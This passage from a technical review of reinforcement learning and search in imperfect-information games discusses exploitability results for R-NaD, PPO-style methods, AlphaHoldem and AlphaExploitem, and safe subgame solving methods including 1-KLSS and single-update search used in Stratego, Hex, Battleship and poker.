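where q(a) is the estimated value of action a and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The second term keeps the strategy close to the reference ρ, and the third limits the size of each step. If ρ is uniform, the second term rewards randomness, much as an "entropy bonus" does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

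The penalty also moves the solution away from the equilibrium. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Two players regularized toward a uniform reference with α = 1 settle on 42.7% rock, 30.6% paper and 26.7% scissors. An opponent can win up to 0.23 per game against this strategy, compared with 0.33 against uniform play.

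A smaller α reduces the distortion. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego agent DeepNash, instead periodically updates the reference to a more recent policy, while training on rewards that include the penalty. In the example, making the first solution the new reference gives a strategy of 46.8%, 32.8% and 20.4%, which is exploitable for only 0.08. Exploitability rises to 0.11 in the third round but is down to 0.06 by the fifth, as the strategy spirals towards equilibrium.

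In both methods the latest policy is the one that plays, so the agent doesn't need a second network to learn an average.

Stratego is much too large for an exact best-response calculation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) surveys how earlier papers evaluated their agents. For the 2022 R-NaD paper, it lists only match results or approximate exploitability in Stratego, with no exact exploitability. DeepNash is therefore one of the agents whose strength has been shown through play. An earlier paper by the DeepNash group computed exact exploitability for a related regularized method in Leduc and a small version of Liar's Dice.

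### The 7,000-run comparison

Most papers in that survey computed exact exploitability in Leduc or games of similar size, the largest of which had 24,576 decision points. A network sees the same few situations repeatedly in such games, but in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote programs that compute exact best responses in five games with millions of decision points, in about 90 seconds or less.

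The five games are Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Hex is a game about connecting opposite edges of a board. None of the five is a poker game. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. In the table, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The last column gives the exploitability of a table-based solution from 512 iterations of a CFR variant.

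| Game | Decision points | Value for first player | Exploitability of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | not given |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 0.0000004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.0004 |

The group compared seven training methods:

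- NFSP
- PSRO, which keeps a population of policies, computes the equilibrium mixture of them and trains a best response to that mixture
- ESCHER, for the CFR family
- R-NaD
- three general policy-gradient methods: MMD and the widely used PPO and PPG.

Every method trained a network with three layers of 512 units for 10 million steps. For each game and method, the researchers tried 50 random settings with three random seeds each, or 5,250 runs in all. They then retrained the five best settings for each game and method with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The experiment took over 345,000 processor hours.

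The three general methods had the lowest exploitability, at roughly equal levels. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

PSRO succeeded only in ordinary Dark Hex, where it sometimes found an exact equilibrium. The first player in that game has a winning strategy that requires no randomness. In the other three board games, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability above 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Giving each best response up to 20 times more training made the results worse, perhaps because the fixed budget of 10 million steps then allowed fewer additions to the population.

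The experiment also suggests that poor settings may explain the weak results of policy gradients in earlier studies better than any basic flaw in the method. Results depended heavily on the entropy bonus, and the best average results came with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. Timbers and colleagues had used OpenSpiel's default settings for their A2C agent in Leduc, which was more exploitable than random play. Their agent for Liar's Dice was also more exploitable than random play, with a NashConv of 1.58 against 1.56.

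Rudolph and colleagues expected policy gradients to win, and their experimental design slightly favoured these methods. The three general methods started from an entropy coefficient that earlier work on MMD had found effective, while most other settings started from the defaults of published code. The group cautions that it tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and neural CFR, that four of the five games are similar to each other, and that preliminary runs suggested all the methods would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The ranking may not carry over to poker.

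### What the remaining exploitability comes from

In checks of their MMD code, Rudolph and colleagues measured the networks' approximate exploitability at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. These are roughly 340 and 200 times the figures for the tabular strategies, which also play without search. The lack of search therefore cannot by itself explain why the networks are so exploitable in these games, because a better stored strategy would fix the problem.

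The comparison is uneven because CFR went through the whole game 512 times. The network trained for only 10 million steps in a game with 27 million decision points, so most of them never came up in training. Its exploitability reflects both limited training and imperfect generalization, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show how much a larger network would help, because every network was the same size. Search during play might reduce these errors, but none of the 7,000 runs used it.

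### AlphaHoldem

Zhao and colleagues presented AlphaHoldem in 2022 as an agent for heads-up no-limit hold'em that learns entirely by reinforcement learning. According to *AlphaExploitem*, which builds on AlphaHoldem, one network processes the cards, another processes the betting in the current hand, and a final stage combines their outputs into action probabilities and an estimate of the hand's value. PPO trains the whole agent at once.

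The agent trains against opponents from a fixed-size league of its own past versions. Each version has an Elo rating, a score based on match results. Periodically, the current agent plays every league member and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own rating is higher.

The league gives the agent varied opponents, which should make it less likely to keep cycling through the same strategies. But the league selects versions that win matches, so if all the versions share a weakness that none has learned to attack, their ratings will not reflect it.

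*AlphaExploitem* says that AlphaHoldem plays at the level of CFR-based agents with a fraction of the computation, and lists it among agents with low exploitability. It cites no exploitability figure to support the latter claim, neither an exact value from a smaller game nor a lower bound from LBR or ABR. Strong play does not imply low exploitability, as LBR's results against Slumbot showed.

Such a policy is easy to test because the network can supply the action probabilities for LBR and ABR without running a solver. ABR also works well against neural policies in games where researchers can check its results. It found 93% of the A2C agent's true NashConv in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice.

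### AlphaExploitem

AlphaHoldem plays each hand without using information from earlier hands. *AlphaExploitem* adds a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent to win more from weak players than an equilibrium strategy would. One transformer, a type of network that processes sequences, summarizes each completed hand, and a second combines the summaries. The agent uses the combined summary, along with the current cards and betting, to choose its action.

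The agent trains against the league, against a larger store of its own past versions, and against a set of deliberately bad players. In Leduc, these include a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "folder" that folds 95% of the time when it can. The developers tested the agent against these players and against others it had never met. They also tested it with its memory of past hands blanked out. The table gives average winnings per hand, and the last row averages the best-response values for each opponent.

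| Strategy | Leduc, training opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, training opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AlphaHoldem-style agent | about 0.5 | not given | about 0.03 | not given |
| AlphaExploitem, no history | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

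In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem used its history of play to win 72% of the possible amount from its training opponents and 60% from new ones, compared with 27% and 28% for equilibrium play. Without the history, the same network won about half as much. Most of its advantage over equilibrium play therefore came from recognizing the opponent, and this carried over to new opponents.

A player who exploits a weak opponent usually becomes exploitable too. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing paper is the best response to a player who favours rock, but an opponent who notices can win every game with scissors.

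The developers tested whether learning to exploit weak players made AlphaExploitem worse against strong ones by playing it against an equilibrium strategy. In Leduc, its average result nearly reached zero by the end of training, and the AlphaHoldem-style agent did about the same. They conclude that exploiting weak players did not make the agent weaker against strong ones. This holds only for an equilibrium opponent, which does not target the agent's weaknesses.

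Nobody computed a best response to AlphaExploitem itself, so its losses against an opponent who tries to exploit it remain unmeasured. In Leduc, computing one would be easy for any given history, because once the past hands are fixed, the network has an ordinary strategy for a small game. An opponent could also try to shape the history, for example by folding constantly until the agent adapted and then switching to strong play. One test opponent in Kuhn poker switched between wild betting and folding, but it did so every 50 hands regardless of how the agent played.

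The Leduc agent's low entropy coefficient is another reason to check. It was between 0.005 and 0.01, well below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues. The best value may differ between games, but too little randomness in training could plausibly make an agent's play exploitable.

### Language models

Language models can also play without search if a program describes the hand to them in words, as in PokerGPT (2024). *AlphaExploitem*, citing a 2026 benchmark by Provost and colleagues, states that language models struggle to match specialized poker agents, especially against equilibrium play. Losing to an equilibrium strategy proves that a policy is exploitable, but it does not show whether the cause is poor knowledge of poker or a failure to randomize correctly.

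## Adding search to a trained network: gains and failures

A trained network can choose actions directly or serve as the blueprint for further solving during play. Running the same network both ways separates the effect of search from that of training. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) made this comparison with an agent that keeps training its network during the game. In small games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, search made weak networks much less exploitable but made some of the strongest ones slightly more exploitable.

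### Training during play

The solver is Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the same policy-gradient method that trained the blueprint. The agent follows these steps each time it acts.

1. It makes a working copy of its network.
2. A second network generates a hidden situation that fits what is known. It does this one action at a time, producing a possible history of the game that includes the deal.
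3. The working copy plays both sides from that situation to the end of the game.
4. The agent updates the working copy from the result and repeats steps 2 and 3 until its time runs out.
5. It chooses its action from the updated copy.

Unlike CFR-based search, the agent never has to list all the situations in the subgame. In large games it discards the updates after each game, because early tests suggested that training on one situation damaged play in other situations that depend on the same weights.

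Kubicek and colleagues compared two ways of sampling the hidden situations. The first assumes that both players have followed the blueprint, so it is a form of unsafe solving. The second, a version of re-solving with an opt-out, samples situations regardless of how likely the opponent was to reach them, and a small temporary network decides whether the opponent enters the subgame or takes a fixed payoff. The usual safety guarantee does not strictly apply because this payoff is the network's estimate of what the opponent would earn if both sides followed the blueprint, not what a best responder would win.

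### Why search can damage a good blueprint

Near equilibrium, a player's actions are almost equally good, so a tiny error in the assumed range can decide which one looks best. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors blueprint chooses rock 33% of the time, paper 34% and scissors 33%. The best reply to it wins an average of 0.01 per game. A second player who searches on the assumption that the opponent follows this blueprint will choose scissors every time, because paper is slightly too frequent. An opponent who switches to rock then wins every game.

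R-NaD limits this damage because it penalizes moving away from a reference strategy. If the values q(a) of the actions are fixed, the solution with reference ρ and penalty weight η is

π(a) ∝ ρ(a) × e^(q(a)/η).

Here q is −0.01 for rock, 0 for paper and 0.01 for scissors. With η = 0.2, the value in the paper's experiments, the formula gives the following results.

| Second player's strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
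|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 33% | 34% | 33% | 0.01 |
| Search, blueprint as fixed reference | 31.4% | 34.0% | 34.7% | 0.026 |
| Search, ten rounds with a moving reference | 18.5% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 0.19 |
| Best response to the assumed beliefs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Moving the reference helps R-NaD in ordinary training. In this subgame, however, the first player's choice is already fixed, so moving the reference only brings the second player closer to the exploitable best response.

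Kubicek and colleagues proved a bound for the fixed reference. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, summed over both players, and no payoff is larger than M, then the solution's exploitability is at most

ε + M × √(4ε/η).

In the example, ε is 0.02 and the bound is 0.65, far above the actual result. A blueprint with a hundredth of that exploitability would have a bound of about 0.06, so the method is safest when the blueprint has the least room for improvement. The bound applies to solving the whole game. When the agent solves separate subgames from assumed beliefs, the bound holds within each subgame, but the combined strategy can be more exploitable.

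The researchers tested this in rock-paper-scissors and in a version of matching pennies where matching tails pays double. All blueprints had an exploitability below 0.02. The strategy stayed near equilibrium with a fixed reference but drifted towards the exploitable best response with a moving one. With the opt-out, exploitability first rose, because the temporary network started with random weights, and then settled slightly above the blueprint's. The researchers attribute the remaining increase to errors in the estimated opt-out payoffs.

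### Exploitability in three small games

The main exploitability test used Leduc hold'em, five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a two-by-two board. For each game, Kubicek and colleagues took one blueprint from near the start, one from the middle and one from the end of a single training run. They ran the search at every decision for 2, 5 or 10 seconds on one graphics processor, combined the results into a complete strategy and computed a best response to it.

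Every search method improved the highly exploitable blueprints, and the opt-out version improved them most. But it slightly raised exploitability when used with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, even when given more time.

The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that the safety guarantee requires the solver to converge, and a few seconds may be too little. Errors can also accumulate, because each later subgame builds on the solutions to earlier ones. The second reason is noise from the sampled games, the generated hidden situations and the estimated opt-out payoffs. This noise matters less for a weak blueprint, whose own errors are much larger, than for a nearly optimal one. More time should help with incomplete convergence, but not with a systematic error in the payoffs.

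### Choosing among safe solutions

The opt-out version unexpectedly beat the one with assumed beliefs, even though unsafe solving often does better when the solver is CFR. This may be partly because R-NaD tends to keep the probability of every action above zero. In their paper on equilibrium refinements, Kubíček and colleagues had shown that forcing the opponent to occasionally enter the subgame leads to better solutions.

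One of their examples shows how much the solutions can differ. Chance picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Player 1, the agent that searches, learns only whether the number is 1, and player 2 learns only whether it is 3. Both secretly choose heads or tails. If the number is 2 or 3, player 1 earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, player 1 earns 2 for a match, 1 for choosing heads against tails, and 0 for choosing tails against heads. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses heads two thirds of the time when the number is 1 and half the time otherwise, and earns 7/9 on average.

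A blueprint that always chooses tails with a 1 and is otherwise correct has an exploitability of 4/9, because player 2 can hold it to 1/3. (The paper's appendix places the mistake at player 1's other decision, but its figures fit only this version.) In the re-solving game, player 2 can opt out and hold player 1 to the blueprint's values. As long as player 1 keeps choosing heads half the time with a 2 or 3, player 2 gains nothing by entering, whatever player 1 does with a 1. The solver may therefore return any probability of heads with a 1, including the blueprint's zero and the correct two thirds. Both are equilibria of the re-solving game, but in the real game the first has an exploitability of 4/9 and the second has none.

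If player 2 must sometimes enter, always choosing tails with a 1 is no longer an equilibrium, because player 2 would respond with heads and player 1 would then do better by switching to heads too. Only a probability of two thirds is stable. Kubíček and colleagues call this kind of refined solution a gadget game sequential equilibrium, where "gadget" refers to the opt-out construction. They proved that for every ordinary solution there is a refined one at least as good against every hand the opponent may hold, so considering only refined solutions need not exclude the best one.

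The change to CFR is small. At the opt-out decision, the opponent's strategy becomes

(1 − ε) × the solver's choice + ε × the forced entries,

with ε = 0.001 in the exploitability tests, which ran 5,000 iterations per subgame, and ε = 0.02 in the matches, where the search looked one move ahead. Full convergence took more iterations than ordinary CFR, but stopping early gave results no worse than leaving out the forced entries.

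### Solving without common knowledge

All the safe methods so far include every situation consistent with what both players publicly know. In heads-up hold'em, this means at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands. In dark chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can reach, a player's own observations may be consistent with 10⁷ positions. Adding every position the opponent might consider possible in any of those can bring the total to 10¹⁴ or more. The methods must then also include every position the player might consider possible in those, and so on.

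Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, proposed first-order knowledge-limited subgame solving (1-KLSS), which keeps only the positions that the searching player considers possible. The player's strategy everywhere else stays fixed at the blueprint.

They also proved that it can make a good blueprint much worse. Suppose player 1 privately sees a random number from 1 to 100. The players then play matching pennies, where player 2 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so player 2 can win an average of 0.04 per game by always choosing heads.

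When player 1 sees the number 17 and searches, the method assumes that the other 99 numbers still produce 52% heads. Always choosing tails with a 17 lowers the overall frequency of heads to 51.48%, which is closer to 50%, so the solver recommends it. But the solver corrects for the whole error in each search separately, so it recommends tails for every other number too. Player 1 then always chooses tails, and player 2 can win every game.

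Zhang and Sandholm give two ways to restore full safety:

- The agent can save each solution in its blueprint and use it only in later games. In the example, the solver would switch the first three numbers to tails and set the fourth to 8% heads. The overall frequency would then be exactly 50%, and later searches would have nothing to correct. The agent has to store every solution, and the current game does not benefit from the search.
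- The agent can decide in advance, at random, where it is allowed to search, so that no two of these decision points influence each other through something the opponent cannot distinguish. In the example every number is linked to every other, so the agent could search with any given number only 1% of the time.

They also proved a weaker guarantee for searching everywhere. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium strategy, no equilibrium strategy of the opponent can exploit the resulting strategy, although other strategies may.

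Zhang and Sandholm tested whether the overcorrection happens in practice by making blueprints with deliberate, systematic mistakes. Most of the blueprints had to spread at least 25% of their probability evenly over the legal actions, but were otherwise as good as possible. The table gives exact exploitability before and after searching at every decision, without either safety measure. Payoffs in each game are scaled to between −1 and 1.

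| Game | Blueprint | With 1-KLSS |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 2×2 | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards, increasing order | 0.17 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| Leduc hold'em | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Leduc, at least 25% folds | 0.0065 | 0.0057 |
| Leduc, at least 25% bets | 0.0097 | 0.0096 |
| Liar's Dice, one five-sided die | 0.181 | 0.125 |
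| 100-matching pennies | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability fell in every standard game, though only slightly in Leduc. It rose more than sevenfold in the last game, a toy example designed to have almost no common knowledge. The overcorrection can therefore happen, but it did not in these standard games. With an exact equilibrium as the blueprint, exploitability stayed at zero in all the games. Unlike the network agent of Kubicek and colleagues, this program solved its subgames exactly, without sampling noise that could worsen a good strategy.

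Zhang and Sandholm built their method for games such as dark chess. They do not expect it to improve on existing search in hold'em, where listing all pairs of hands is already manageable. Their dark chess agent ran on six processor cores and had no blueprint. It beat a version of itself limited to a one-move search of this kind by 59.5 to 40.5, but lost 9–1 to the top-rated human.

### A single update

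*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) presents a search method that improves only the agent's current decision, by as much as one more step of training would. The method does not solve a subgame or need a public belief state.

1. The agent samples hidden situations that fit its own observations, assuming blueprint play.
2. For each situation, it tries every legal action and plays the rest of the game with the blueprint.
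3. It averages the results to estimate a value q(a) for each action.
4. It applies one update of a training algorithm to the blueprint's probabilities and chooses an action from the result.

For zero-sum games, the update is one step of magnetic mirror descent, starting from the blueprint. Without the penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, the new strategy is proportional to π(a) × e^(s × q(a)), where s is the step size. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a step of size 5 gives the same strategy as search with the blueprint as a fixed reference and η = 0.2. In longer games the two methods differ because repeated training also changes later play, and therefore the values.

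Sokota and colleagues measured approximate exploitability in 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe by training a DQN exploiter for 10 million steps. On their scale, 100 means the exploiter wins every game. Their blueprint chose legal moves uniformly at random, so the simulations needed little compute. The search used only ten sampled situations.

| Agent | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
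|---|---|---|
| Random play | 74 | 78 |
| Random play with search | 50 | 50 |
| Network after 1 million training steps, no search | 34 | 37 |
| Network after 10 million training steps, no search | 20 | 15 |

Search removed about a third of the random player's approximate exploitability, but a modest amount of training without search reduced it more. When the researchers added search to the network trained for 1 million steps, its match results tended to improve, but they did not measure how exploitable that combination was.

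In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, search with a related update raised a network's average score from 24.24 to 24.62, taking about 2 seconds per move. Exploitability does not apply to Hanabi because the players share one score. The best methods based on public belief states scored about the same but took 180 to 450 seconds per move. In a variant with more hidden cards, the 2-second search raised the score from 23.66 to 24.28, compared with 24.18 for a method that took 310 seconds. Too large an update step reduced the gain and could make play worse than the blueprint, because the values are calculated on the assumption that the agent still plays roughly as the blueprint would.

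### Stratego and other large games

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a Stratego agent that uses this kind of search. Stratego allows more than 10³³ arrangements of the pieces. Ataraxos samples likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves from them, then makes one update to its policy for the current move. It uses a network without search to choose its own starting arrangement.

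*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the revised version of the paper, reports that Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt to him and had time between games to look for weaknesses, so the match was a harder test than a single session would have been. Even so, 20 games against one person are weak evidence of how much a best responder could win. The score also reflects the combined effect of the network and search. Comparing Ataraxos with DeepNash, the earlier Stratego agent, which played without search, would not isolate the effect of search because their training also differed.

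Kubicek and colleagues compared the single update with their own longer training in ten-card Goofspiel and in Battleship on 7×7 and 10×10 boards. The searching agent had 10 or 30 seconds per decision and played against a network from a separate training run. With the single update, the agent used the extra time to improve its estimates of the action values.

In Battleship, a network with search won over 80% of games against one without it. All the longer methods did better than the single update, which gained little in Battleship. The assumed-belief version often beat the opt-out version, the reverse of the exploitability results for weak blueprints in the small games. The researchers suggest that the opt-out version learns more slowly because it scales down each update by the probability that the opponent enters the subgame. More time helped the methods that sampled from every state consistent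 with public information, but seemed to hurt the one that used only the searching player's own knowledge.

The opponents received the same extra time and used it to train further from the start of the game. The comparison was less even than this suggests, because each blueprint had already trained for 72 GPU-hours, and 30 seconds is about one part in 8,600 of that. The test shows that a few seconds are better spent on the current position than on the whole game, but it doesn't show how much additional training would match the benefit of search.

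In 7×7 Battleship, the researchers also played each version against a program that places its ships at random and hunts for the opponent's in a checkerboard pattern, as strong human players often do. The longer search methods again clearly improved on the network alone, and the single update helped less. The differences among the longer methods were too small to rank them.
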